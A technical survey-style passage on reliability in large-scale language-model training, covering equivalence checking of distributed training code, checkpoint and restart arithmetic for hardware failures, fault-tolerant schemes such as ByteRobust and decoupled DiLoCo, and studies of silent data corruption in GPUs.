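The thresholds work only if layers don't amplify small errors much. In the backward pass, an error can grow by a factor C in every layer. If C is 1.01, an error grows 3.6-fold over 128 layers, but if C is 1.05, it grows more than 500-fold and could be as large as the effect of a fault. The TTrace paper proves that C is likely to be close to 1 for the layers of a newly initialized transformer. In its tests with up to 128 layers, rounding errors stayed near the precision of bf16, while the two faults examined in detail caused errors about 100 times larger.

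TTrace detected all 11 known silent faults that the team reproduced from Megatron-LM and a companion library, including two in which the code scaled the loss wrongly. The team also tried many combinations of parallelism in the latest versions and found three new faults, all of which Nvidia confirmed. In one, the code did not exchange gradients for normalization weights, which could make copies of those weights diverge, as they did in BLOOM.

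The one-device reference program is usually simpler and so less likely to be wrong, but a large model doesn't fit on one device. Engineers have to test a smaller version or accept some parallelism in the reference. TTrace also cannot detect a fault in how the framework prepared the data, because it feeds both programs the same data.

### Proving that two programs are equivalent

A comparison on one batch tests only that batch. A proof can show that two programs agree for every input. Suppose a layer multiplies the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 by weights of 1 and adds the results, which gives 10. If two ranks handle two inputs each, they get 3 and 7, and an all-reduce gives both ranks 10. The same argument works with letters in place of numbers:

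x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + x₄w₄ = (x₁w₁ + x₂w₂) + (x₃w₃ + x₄w₄)

The ranks would continue with 3 and 7 if the all-reduce were missing, and both would continue with 20 if it ran twice. Neither result equals the original expression, so a proof would fail.

TrainVerify, a 2025 system, applies this idea to whole training programs. Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues explain in *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) that it translates both programs into logical formulas, which a general-purpose solver then tries to prove equal. TrainVerify first shrinks the tensors to make this feasible, but verifying a model with 405 billion weights can still take days. Entangle, a related tool, checks that a distributed model refines the sequential one, which roughly means that one can rebuild the sequential outputs from the distributed outputs.

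Zulkifli and colleagues built a faster tool, Scalify, which compares two graphs, one for a single device and one for many. Each node is an operation, and each arrow shows where its result goes. Scalify first records how the inputs correspond, for example that 32 ranks each hold one slice of a matrix. It then applies rewrite rules to the graphs. For example, multiplying two tensors split along the dimension being summed gives partial sums, and an all-reduce turns partial sums into the full result. If the rules show that the final outputs are equal, Scalify reports that the graphs are equivalent. Otherwise, it identifies the first operations whose inputs match but whose results don't.

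Scalify checks one layer at a time and reuses its results for identical layers. On an ordinary six-core processor, it verified Llama-3.1-405B, a model with 126 layers, in 2 minutes and 37 seconds. It detected 17 of 19 known faults, including four missing and four unnecessary all-reduces. The two it missed arose outside the compiler's graph-building stage. It also found five previously unknown faults in Amazon's software.

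These tests covered only inference, the forward pass that a finished model uses to produce answers. They don't show how well Scalify works on gradients, optimizers or the averaging of the loss. A failed proof doesn't always mean there is a fault, because Scalify may lack the rule it needs to recognize two correct graphs as equivalent.

*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) presents Emerge, a tool that creates its own rules. Emerge runs two implementations, looks for tensors with matching values, and proposes a rule that would explain the match. A solver proves the rule where possible. Where a kernel's inner workings are not visible, Emerge tests the rule on random inputs instead, which makes it usable on more software but gives a weaker guarantee. In comparisons of the Hugging Face and vLLM versions of models, again only for inference, Emerge found 10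 of 13 known faults and 8 new ones.

Proofs of this kind usually ignore rounding. An optimizer could therefore be proved correct even if bf16 rounding makes all its updates vanish. Scalify can detect that two programs use different number formats, but it doesn't calculate how much the difference matters.

### Comparing one step with an independent program

If a framework's code for a new layer is wrong, its one-device and many-device versions may share the mistake, and comparing them would not reveal it. *Plumbline* therefore compares the framework's gradients with those from the implementation in the model's official release, which is usually written for Hugging Face's library.

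To make the comparison affordable, Wen and colleagues use only the first few layers of the released model, with their real weights, and make sure that every type of layer is included. The reference runs in fp32 on an ordinary processor, one document at a time. It therefore shares no kernels, parallelism or packing with the framework. The check changes one setting at a time from the published recipe and computes this error for each component, such as attention or the experts:

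s = ‖g − g_ref‖/‖g_ref‖

Here g is the component's gradient in the framework and g_ref is its gradient in the reference. If they are equal, s is 0. If g is 8 times g_ref, s is 7. If a fault zeroes a quarter of the entries in g, and all entries in g_ref have the same magnitude, s is √0.25, or 0.5.

Correct code also gives an s above zero, because of rounding. *Plumbline* measures two noise floors. F₁ is the value of s between two runs of the unchanged recipe, and F₂ is its value between the reference in bf16 and the reference in fp32. A component fails if

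s > 4 × max(F₁, F₂)

With a noise floor of 1%, for example, the limit would be 4%.

Comparing components separately is important because a fault in a small component can be too small to notice in the total error. Suppose the gradient of the query-normalization weights accounts for 0.1% of the norm of the whole gradient. If a fault makes it 8 times too large, the error in the whole gradient is 0.7%, well below the 4% limit, but the error measured for those weights alone is 700%.

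The limit of four times the noise floor leaves little margin on either side. In tests of three models on three frameworks, runs of the unchanged recipe without a known defect had errors up to 3.44 times the floor, while steps that failed because of a known defect had errors at least 4.35 times the floor. The 4.35 figure includes only defects that the check caught, so it doesn't show how many milder ones stayed below the limit.

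An easier check is to compare benchmark scores. *AdNanny* (2026), a paper on a language model for advertising, compares its Megatron-based trainer with the Hugging Face implementation of DeepSeek's model. The scores differed by 0.64 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and by 0.24 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Scores this close rule out a badly loaded model, but they are little evidence that the backward pass is correct. The paper also compares the loss and final accuracy on a smaller training task.

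### Faults that can escape all these comparisons

Comparing a result with a reference reveals a fault only if the reference doesn't share it. In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, which most training frameworks use. Comparing CPU results with GPU results would have missed 30 of them. One likely reason is that both use much of the same library code, so they give the same wrong answer. About three quarters of the bugs had been there for more than three years. Some would never affect training, since the count includes problems such as wrong messages. Still, the results show that agreement between two chips is weak evidence of correctness when both run the same software.

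*Plumbline* reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Some frameworks train with the same Hugging Face code that the check uses as its reference, so the check can't find bugs in that code. The newest models may have no reference at all. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no Hugging Face version when Wen and colleagues tested it, so they could not use the step check on its layers. They suggest using the model's inference code, which covers only the forward pass, or comparing each setting with the framework's standard one, which would miss errors common to both. A company that invents a new layer has to write its own reference. A slow, simple version by a second engineer would help, though both engineers could misread the design in the same way.

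Other faults appear only after many steps. Suppose a program stores its count of processed tokens in a signed 32-bit integer, which can't go above about 2.1 billion. With 4.2 million tokens per step, the counter overflows after 512 steps. If the program uses the count to choose the next data, it could jump to the wrong place in the dataset without an error. Neither a one-step comparison nor a 100-step test would reach that point.

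Even a long test needs a standard for judging its result. *Plumbline* records how a new run compares with an earlier accepted run of the same recipe, but it doesn't yet use the comparison to pass or fail the new run. A program can also check invariants throughout a run, such as that copies agree and that counters only go up. Such checks would have revealed the tensor-parallel bug that made Hugging Face restart SmolLM3 only if someone had already written down, or a tool had already learned, the relation that the bug broke.

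## Hardware failures that stop the run

A failed chip usually stops the whole job within minutes, whereas some software faults go unnoticed for weeks. The failure rarely harms the model, because the run can resume from a checkpoint, but it does waste time. The lost time grows with the number of chips, and at around 100,000 chips it is so large that developers are changing how the chips work together.

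### Why one dead chip stops the others

In a ring all-reduce, each rank waits for a chunk of the gradient from its neighbour. If a chip fails, the next rank never receives its data, and the stall spreads around the ring. Chips that share a layer with the failed one stall even earlier. After a timeout, the communication software reports an error and every process exits. The usual remedy is to replace the machine, restart all the processes and load the latest checkpoint.

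A single processor that slows down without failing can delay thousands of others, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a model with 405 billion weights.

### How failures add up

Suppose each chip, together with its share of servers, cables and switches, causes one interruption every m days on average. If these faults are independent, a job on N chips has an interruption every M days, where

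M = m/N

Llama 3's training run provides a historical baseline, with 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. Of these, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Unexpected interruptions occurred every 186 minutes on average, or almost eight times a day. Multiplying 54 days by 16,384 GPUs and dividing by 419 gives an m of about 2,100 days, or one unexpected interruption per GPU in nearly six years.

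The same rate predicts 1.3 interruptions a week on 384 GPUs, and BLOOM's developers saw one or two GPU failures a week on that many, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). For 480 GPUs the rate predicts 1.6 interruptions a week, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week. Failure rates differ between clusters, however, so the formula is more reliable for predicting interruptions as one cluster grows than for comparing two clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a mean of 7.9 hours between failures for Meta jobs on 1,024 GPUs, where Llama 3's rate would predict about 50 hours.

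At the failure rate of Llama 3's training run, 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 30 minutes. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues estimate 18 minutes for Meta's hardware in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). But their job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Assuming eight GPUs per server, that rate would mean an interruption every 50 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. Efficiency forecasts for runs of this size depend heavily on which estimate is right.

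### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints limit the work that a failure destroys, but saving takes time too. Suppose the system saves after every T minutes of training, and each save halts training for C minutes. Saving then adds C/T minutes to every minute of training. A failure can strike anywhere between two saves, so on average it destroys T/2 minutes of work. With a failure every M minutes, that adds another T/(2M). The extra time is therefore

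C/T + T/(2M)

The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to T, −C/T² + 1/(2M), equals zero. This gives

T = √(2CM)

At that interval the two terms are equal and add up to √(2C/M). If a save takes one minute and failures come every 186 minutes, as in Llama 3's run, the system should save about every 19 minutes and will lose about 10% of its time. Restarts add roughly R/M, where R is the time each one takes.

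If failures come ten times as often, the loss from saving and repeated work grows only by √10, but the loss from restarts grows tenfold:

| | M = 186 minutes | M = 18.6 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval, √(2CM) | 19.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |
| Extra time for saving and repeated work | 10% | 33% |
| Extra time for 10-minute restarts | 5% | 54% |
| Useful share of elapsed time, simple estimate | 86% | 54% |
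| Useful share of elapsed time, exact formula | 85% | 41% |

The simple estimate weakens in the second column because it assumes that failures are rare compared with the interval and the restart. When they are not, a failure may interrupt a save or a restart, or strike several times before the next checkpoint is complete. For failures that occur at random at a constant rate, the exact share is

T / [M × e^(R/M) × (e^((T+C)/M) − 1)]

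Real failure rates also change over time, but the table still shows where time is lost. At ten times the failure rate, no choice of T could keep a run with ten-minute restarts efficient. Llama 3's developers shortened both job start-up and checkpointing, and kept useful training above 90% of elapsed time.

### Copies in memory and spare machines

Writing a checkpoint to memory instead of remote storage makes C much smaller. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that copies each rank's state to its own machine's main memory and to a second machine. Most of the copying happens while the chips compute. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, each save halted training for at most 0.04 seconds, and saving after every step slowed training by less than 1%. With C that small and M at 186 minutes, the formula gives an interval of about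 30 seconds between saves.

A backup has to survive whatever destroys the original. ByteRobust sometimes removes a whole group of machines at once, so it stores each backup outside all the parallel groups the original belongs to.

Spare machines shorten the restart. The LLM360 K2 team kept four spare machines beside the 60 in use. ByteRobust tests its spares, loads them with the right software and keeps them in a low-power sleep. It estimates from past failure rates how many machines might fail together, and provides enough spares for 99% of cases. For a job on 1,024 machines, four are enough. In simulated failures, using these spares made restarts nearly 11 times faster than sending the whole job back to the scheduler.

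Some of the restart time still grows with the size of the job. At Meta, connecting all the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a restart at this scale takes up to 10 minutes, even with spares ready.

### How ByteRobust isolates suspects

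Restarting a job is of little use if the faulty machine is still in it, and finding that machine can take longer than the restart. ByteRobust is designed to remove a few healthy machines along with the faulty one rather than leave thousands waiting for an exact diagnosis.

ByteRobust checks each machine's operating system every 2 seconds, its GPUs every 10 and its network every 30, instead of waiting about 10 minutes for a timeout. When an alarm clearly points to one machine, ByteRobust removes that machine at once. Otherwise it stops the job and runs tests. If every machine passes, it assumes the fault was temporary and restarts the job. If the job fails again, it undoes recent code changes. In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, removing a machine after an alarm resolved 33% of failures, restarting alone resolved 23%, and undoing code changes resolved 9%.

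When a job hangs, ByteRobust collects a stack trace (the list of functions currently running) from every process and groups identical traces. It treats the processes in the largest groups as healthy. In one example, machines 0 to 11 had reached the gradient exchange, while machines 12 to 15 were stuck at earlier points. Those four formed one pipeline, so the system removed them all. In a 9,600-GPU job, a pipeline has eight machines, and usually only one or two of them are faulty.

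For about 1% of failures, ByteRobust has to search for the faulty machine by replaying a shortened version of the job on small groups of machines. It does this mainly when chips return wrong results without crashing. With 24 machines numbered from 0, for example, it first tests groups of four consecutive machines, then regroups the machines by the remainder when their number is divided by six. If the group 12, 13, 14, 15 and the group 1, 7, 13, 19 both fail, machine 13 is faulty. The method assumes that only one machine is faulty, which has usually been the case at ByteDance.

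Meta's engineers locate hangs by recording which GPUs are waiting for which others and following the chain to its end. In a test with about 1,500 planted failures, their tool picked the right server 97.8% of the time.

ByteRobust kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs productive for up to 97% of elapsed time, measured as a running average. The average later fell slightly, when new code for long texts caused failures and the ageing cluster became less reliable.

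### Continuing with fewer machines

Training can also continue on the healthy chips while the failed ones recover. In the run behind *Gemini 2.5*, Google's system dropped the affected slice, a group of closely connected chips, and continued with the rest. Each interruption lasted tens of seconds, compared with 10 minutes or more under the older method of waiting for healthy machines. Until the slice returned, training ran at about 97% of its normal throughput.

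Over the whole run, the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. Removing and restoring slices took about half of the remainder, or roughly 3.3% of the total time, and rare cases in which this method failed took the other half. At 30 seconds each, interruptions would have occurred about every 15 minutes, which fits Google's account of several an hour.

Google has also published a small demonstration of the software, in which a single controlling program on an ordinary processor keeps running when an accelerator machine fails. An engineer killed part of a 48-chip job, and about 13 seconds later the controller received an error. It confirmed that the latest checkpoint was complete, waited about 50 seconds for a replacement and reloaded the model in 5 seconds. Training resumed after 1 minute 50 seconds and had to repeat 88 steps, or about 14 seconds of work. Instead of waiting for a full set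 of chips, as this job did, the software can also reload the checkpoint on the surviving slices and continue training.

Salpekar and colleagues tested a similar idea on 98,000 GPUs in four buildings. They divided the GPUs into 12 replicas, each with 8,192 GPUs and a full copy of a model with several trillion weights. When one replica fails, the other 11 continue training. They estimate that this reduces the time each failure halts the entire run from 10 minutes to 3, and raises effective training time from 44% to 80%.

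Both percentages are calculations that assume a failure every 18 minutes. With ordinary restarts, 8 of those 18 minutes are productive. In the new system, all 12 replicas work for 8 minutes and 11 of them for another 7:

(8 + 7 × 11/12)/18 = 80%

In the one full-scale test, the failure stopped the run for about 3 minutes, and the replica's return added roughly 100 seconds. With that total, the same formula gives 72%. Two flaws caused 90 seconds of the delay. One was in a mechanism that prevents sudden changes in power demand when all the GPUs stop at once. The team had since found remedies for both flaws but had not repeated the test. If failures came every 50 minutes instead of every 18, ordinary restarts would give 80%, and the new system, with the 3-minute stop, would give about 93%.

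### Switches that route around a failed rack

Google's TPU chips are arranged in a three-dimensional grid, so a missing rack would leave a hole. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) explains how optical switches avoid this. Each rack contains a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 chips. Fixed electrical cables connect the chips inside a cube, and 96 optical links run from its faces to switches with tiny movable mirrors. The system can turn these mirrors in milliseconds to connect any healthy cubes into a complete grid.

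A full Ironwood system has 144 cubes, or 9,216 chips. It can run four jobs of 32 cubes each and still have 16 cubes to spare. If each cube were healthy 99% of the time, all 144 would be healthy together only 24% of the time, but at least 128, the number the four jobs need, would be healthy almost always.

Vasudev and Pichika (2026), in *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs*, put Google's actual figure at 130 or more healthy cubes for 95% of the month. A customer who needs 99% of the month should plan for 125. When a chip fails, the job stops and has to load the lost state on a new cube, but the switches let it resume with the same number of chips in the same arrangement, without waiting for a repair.

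### Loosening the synchronization

All these methods still require the working ranks to combine their gradients at every step. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They divide the chips into groups called learners, eight for example, and each learner trains its own copy of the model without ever waiting for the others.

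The method splits the weights into 24 fragments. At each step, the learners send one fragment to a central synchronizer, which runs on ordinary processors. The synchronizer needs a reply from only one learner, but waits briefly for more. It averages the learners' changes to that fragment since the last exchange, leaving out any learner that has failed and giving more weight to those that have processed more tokens. It then uses this average as a gradient to update a shared version of the fragment, and sends the result back.

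Douillard and colleagues simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year. They define goodput as the share of the cluster's time that goes into useful steps.

| | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72% | 27% |
| Continuing with fewer slices | 88% | 58% |
| Eight independent learners | 98% | 88% |

One failure per chip per year is nearly six times Llama 3's rate. At Llama 3's rate, about 870,000 GPUs would produce as many failures as the 150,000 chips in the simulation.

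To test whether model quality drops, the team trained models on about a thousand chips and simulated the failures of the larger clusters. A model with 5 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens with failures simulated for 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks with eight learners and 69.7 with the slice method. The largest model in the comparisons had 9 billion weights, so the tests don't cover models anywhere near large enough to need so many chips.

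How long the synchronizer waits for learners affects the model's quality. In a test with two generations of chips, which ran at different speeds, the average score on vision benchmarks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 when the synchronizer went ahead as soon as one learner replied. A short extra wait brought it back to 37.0. Independent learners also change the training recipe, because each updates weights that the others haven't seen, so developers have to test the method and tune its settings as they would for any other change.

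### Why efficiency figures are hard to compare

Companies summarize all this in one percentage, but they measure different things:

| Source | Chips | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | useful training time / elapsed time | over 90% |
| Wan and colleagues | 9,600 | productive training time / elapsed time | up to 97% |
| *Gemini 2.5* | several groups of 8,960 | time spent computing, including repeated steps | 93.4% |
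| Salpekar and colleagues | about 32,000 | effective training time | 95–97% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 98,000 | the same, calculated from an assumed failure rate | 80% |

About 4.5% of the steps computed in the Gemini 2.5 run were repeats or later discarded. Leaving them out lowers the 93.4% figure to about 89%. Jouppi and colleagues define goodput as the rate of effective training progress, but still cite the run's goodput as 93%. Meta's figures of 44% and 80% don't account for the work lost between the last checkpoint and a failure. This inflates the figure for ordinary restarts more than the one for the new system, because in the new system a returning replica copies the current state from a healthy one.

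These percentages measure how much of the time the chips are productive, not how fast they work during that time. During ByteDance's two long runs, engineers improved the code until the chips did 1.25 and 1.58 times as much useful arithmetic per second as at the start, which barely affects the productive share of time. That share can also leave out idle spares, which were 4 of the 64 machines in the LLM360 K2 cluster. A fairer comparison would divide the number of new tokens that contribute to the final model by the number that all the reserved chips could have processed at full speed.

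### What a resized run must preserve

Replacing a dead machine with an identical one leaves the training recipe unchanged, provided the restored state is exact. When a restart brings in new code, ByteDance's engineers sometimes rewind the run by a few steps and check that the new losses match the old ones bit for bit. A run that continues with fewer machines can't normally pass this test, because changing the number of ranks changes the order in which the gradients are added. Engineers then have to make sure that nothing more important than this order changes.

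All ranks must apply the same update, or none may. In Meta's system, a failure can occur after only some ranks of a replica have received the combined gradient. One rank therefore checks whether all the others in its replica have finished. If they have, the replica updates its weights. If not, it discards the gradients and tries again. A replica that falls behind copies the weights and optimizer state from one that is ahead.

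The healthy replicas compute step 100 while a returning replica copies the state from the end of step 99. At the end of step 100, the returning replica joins the gradient exchange with a gradient of zero, receives the same sum as the others and makes the same update, so all the replicas start step 101 with the same weights. If only 11 of the 12 replicas computed a gradient but the code still divides the sum by 12, the average is 8% too small.

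Meta's researchers also required the system to train on every batch exactly once, so a returning replica resumes its own share of the data where it stopped. The run still uses the same data, but in a different order, because the delayed batches train a later version of the model.

With 11 of 12 replicas, each step also processes a smaller batch. Salpekar and colleagues recommend scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, which here lowers it by 4%. They tested the effect of smaller batches on mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active weights, trained on 500 billion tokens. In the harshest test, they removed three replicas at a time for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. The loss fluctuated but returned to that of an undisturbed run, and adjusting the learning rate made the fluctuations smaller. They ran these tests on only 256 GPUs, and the full-scale test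 was too short to show any effect on the finished model.

Developers who don't want the batch to shrink can have the surviving replicas process the missing share in extra passes, which makes each step slower. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assigns each portion of the data to several groups of machines in advance, so another group can supply the gradient when one fails. This takes two to three times as much computation. In simulations with up to 600,000 GPUs, it shortened training by 40% to 50% compared with traditional replication, which needs more duplicate work.

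## Hardware that computes wrong answers silently

In silent data corruption (SDC), a chip keeps running but sometimes returns a wrong result. In experiments, most such errors did little harm to the model, but a few ruined it, and the loss curve often looked normal.

### Where the errors come from

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces lasting defects to three origins. Some chips leave the factory with a flaw that the manufacturer's tests missed. Others have a weak structure that fails early in use. The rest become defective as their transistors and wiring wear out.

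A defect may hold one wire permanently at 0 or 1, or it may only slow a circuit down. Every circuit has to finish its work before the next tick of the chip's clock, and one that is slightly too slow passes on a wrong value. This may happen only at a certain voltage or temperature, or with certain data, so a chip can pass a test and still fail during training.

Particle strikes can also flip a bit in a healthy chip, which works normally afterwards. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, consider silent data corruption from this cause comparatively rare on Earth.

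Error-correcting memory catches few of these faults. It stores check bits with each piece of data, which typically let the hardware correct one flipped bit and detect two. But if an arithmetic unit multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 7, the memory stores 7 with the correct check bits for 7. The data and check bits match, so the hardware reports no error.

### How often it happens

The clearest defect rates are for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in servers. In 2021, Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reported on a study of more than a million of Alibaba's CPUs, in which about 3.6 in every 10,000 caused silent data corruption (SDC).

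The best-known figures for accelerators are for disrupted training runs rather than defective chips. Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions (1.4%) in Llama 3's training to silent data corruption (SDC), or one incident per 400 years of GPU time. Google estimated that SDC occurred every week or two while it trained the first Gemini models. These figures can't include corruption that nobody noticed.

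### How one chip's error reaches every copy

Data parallelism spreads an error because the all-reduce gives every rank the same combined gradient. Suppose 1,000 ranks each compute a bf16 value of 0.001 for one entry of the gradient, and a fault flips one bit of one rank's value. Flipping the last fraction bit changes that value by less than 1% and the average by less than 0.001%. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes the value to about 3.4 × 10³⁵ and the average to about 3.4 × 10³². Every rank then applies the same wrong update, so the copies of the model remain identical and comparing them would not detect the error.

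Gradient clipping limits the damage but discards the whole gradient for that step. To compute the gradient's norm, the code squares the corrupted entry, which overflows even fp32 and makes the norm infinite. Clipping then multiplies the gradient by 1/∞, which is zero. Altenbernd and colleagues saw this happen on a single GPU. The optimizer then moves the weights using only its average of past gradients, so in the example, one wrong bit would waste the work of 1,000 ranks for that step.

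### Training on real faulty machines

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine that ran the same training program. The compiler set the order of all operations, so healthy machines produced bit-for-bit identical results and any difference had to come from faulty hardware.

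The first experiment examined the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in a 16-layer model. After each part, the software replaced the faulty machine's result with the healthy one's, so errors couldn't build up. Three machines made no errors in this test. The average share of wrong numbers in attention's forward pass was 2.9% on the worst machine, but less than one in 60,000 on 13 of the 15. The errors often came in bursts, and some values were wrong by a factor of more than 100.

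In the second experiment, the machines trained a model of Llama 3 8B's size and started every step from the same weights. Ma and colleagues measured the size of the gradient error relative to the true gradient:

‖g_faulty − g_healthy‖/‖g_healthy‖

In its worst step, the median machine had an error of 0.8%. The largest error on any machine was 5.1%.

The third experiment let errors accumulate over 2,500 steps of pretraining. The loss on every faulty machine stayed nearly identical to the healthy machine's, but the weights drifted away. They drifted at similar rates on most machines, even though some made far more errors than others. This suggests that errors mainly start the drift, and the ordinary dynamics of training then widen the gap.

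Training can take a different path and still produce an equally good model. When the team fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an existing model, on question-answering tasks, most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from that model's no more than two healthy models' answers differ when the same training data is put in a different order. But on one faulty machine, the loss spiked near the end of training on a reading task, and the finished model got every test question wrong, while the healthy machine's model scored 90.8%. The same faulty machine produced good models on two other tasks.

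Each of these machines did all the computation for its model, whereas in a run with 1,000 machines, averaging would divide one machine's gradient error by 1,000. But 2,500 steps is a short run, and a larger model may respond differently. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, another study on real faulty hardware, reports that the harm depends strongly on how stable training is.

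### Faults injected into matrix multiplication

Real defects are hard to control, so Altenbernd and colleagues at TU Berlin created faults in a healthy GPU. Their software flipped chosen bits in the inputs of matrix-multiply instructions, let the instruction run, and then restored the original inputs. Only flips in the exponent measurably affected the loss. Faults in the backward pass did much more damage than those in the forward pass.

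The damage also depended on how often the fault occurred. With one harmful fault in a model of 60 million weights, the loss after 1,000 steps was:

| Steps with a fault | Loss |
|---|---|
| none | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| every step | 7.38 |

Longer tests used models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. A fault struck every 100 steps on average and lasted up to five steps. After 10,000 steps, the largest model's loss was 3.34, compared with 3.26 without faults, and the gap was slightly larger for the smaller models. Each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. These runs were stress tests, in which the team injected faults into the most sensitive kernels, much more often than developers report from real runs. But the team avoided the highest exponent bits, where faults are more likely to produce not-a-number values.

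### Permanent defects in one GPU of sixteen

Tyagi and colleagues studied defects that stay in a chip for the rest of a run. They simulated faults in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then trained GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million weights on 16 GPUs, and reproduced on one of those GPUs the patterns that the chip's error detection had missed. They completed 7,664 runs.

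Depending on the model and number format, 57% to 76% of runs ended with a perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) within 1% of normal. For the smaller model, the results were:

| Format | Unaffected | Finished with changed perplexity | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp16 | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bf16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| fp8 | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank fp8 as the most resilient format because the fp8 runs that did not crash stayed closest to normal, but fp8 runs also crashed most often. A developer who mainly fears silent damage might still prefer fp8, since a crash at least shows that something is wrong.

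The runs that went wrong fell into four groups. In the first, the loss spiked and recovered. In the second, not-a-number values became so frequent that training could no longer recover. In the third, there were no such values, but the loss settled too high. In the fourth, the loss looked normal while the weights drifted steadily. Models from the first and fourth groups had near-normal perplexity but scored lower on two language tests, so a good final loss doesn't rule out damage.

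Defects that corrupted at most 1% of steps did not harm perplexity, but those that corrupted around 5% began to. When a defect corrupted every step in fp16, the median perplexity was 28.58, close to the normal 28.54. But in the worst 5% of runs, perplexity was at least 192, which corresponds to a loss of 5.26 instead of 3.35.

### Errors that fade and errors that last

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a layer are most vulnerable. They trained two small models, with 124 million and 135 million weights, and flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers in one component at 1% of the training steps. They compared the largest rise in the loss during the run with the rise remaining at the end.

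Errors in attention values or in the feed-forward part (MLP) caused the largest immediate jumps in the loss, but these faded as normal training continued. Errors in queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. The softmax limits how much such an error can change a layer's output, because the attention weights must still add up to 1, but the head attends to the wrong tokens, which biases the update. The pattern held in one of the models when the team changed the layer, the fault rate or the count of corrupted numbers.

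In the backward pass, the component mattered less than the size of the gradient. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 makes a number larger, and flipping it from 1 to 0 makes it smaller. Small gradients have more zeros in their exponents, so a flip is more likely to enlarge them. In bf16, for example, flipping one particular bit of 0.00000001 multiplies it by 65,536. If loss scaling first multiplies all gradients by 2¹⁵, that bit is already 1, and flipping it divides the number by 65,536 instead, which does little harm.

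The three injection studies reached different conclusions about how robust the forward pass is to faults. Altenbernd and colleagues found it robust. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in forward outputs caused far more crashes than errors in weight gradients, and Xia and colleagues found that corrupting queries and keys did lasting damage. The size of the faults may explain much of the disagreement. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into a tiny part of one GPU, while Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time.

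### Why injected faults may mislead

Random bit flips do not imitate many real defects well. In the H100 simulations, a fault in a matrix unit corrupted small square patches of the output, and one in a cache corrupted an entire row. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulates a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates, also documents errors that affect several bits at once and cluster in groups of threads.

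Real faults also depend on the workload, whereas an injected fault occurs whenever the experimenter triggers it. One of Ma and colleagues' machines made errors at every step during normal training but very rarely when the software paused to compare results after each part of a layer. The checks kept the chip less busy, which probably made the fault rarer.

Researchers who experiment on real machines can study only defects that some test has already caught, so they miss the subtlest ones. They can explore those with fault injection, but it doesn't measure how often such defects occur.

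### Screening machines before and between jobs

The simplest defence is to test the hardware regularly. In 2022, Dixit and colleagues at Meta described two ways to test the company's servers. One runs long tests while a machine is out of service for maintenance, and the other runs very short tests alongside normal work. The cloud provider in Ma and colleagues' study tests its accelerators when it installs them and whenever a customer returns them. These tests include a small training run with known correct results.

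Screening machines between jobs takes no time away from training, but a large run may occupy its machines for months. Some of the 15 faulty machines passed their first tests and began to fail only after they had been used in training.

General tests can also miss a fault that only certain data trigger. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) reports that GPUs at ByteDance often passed stress tests but failed on particular training inputs. ByteDance's tool therefore reruns the exact workload and data that caused the trouble. It has dealt with 40 incidents in production, but it works only once engineers suspect a problem.

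Jouppi and colleagues describe the tests that Google built into its Ironwood chip. The matrix unit can run its own test patterns in the factory and in the datacenter. During training, the vector unit, which handles most other arithmetic, uses otherwise idle time to replay randomly chosen instructions on a different part of the unit. If the results differ, the chip may be faulty.

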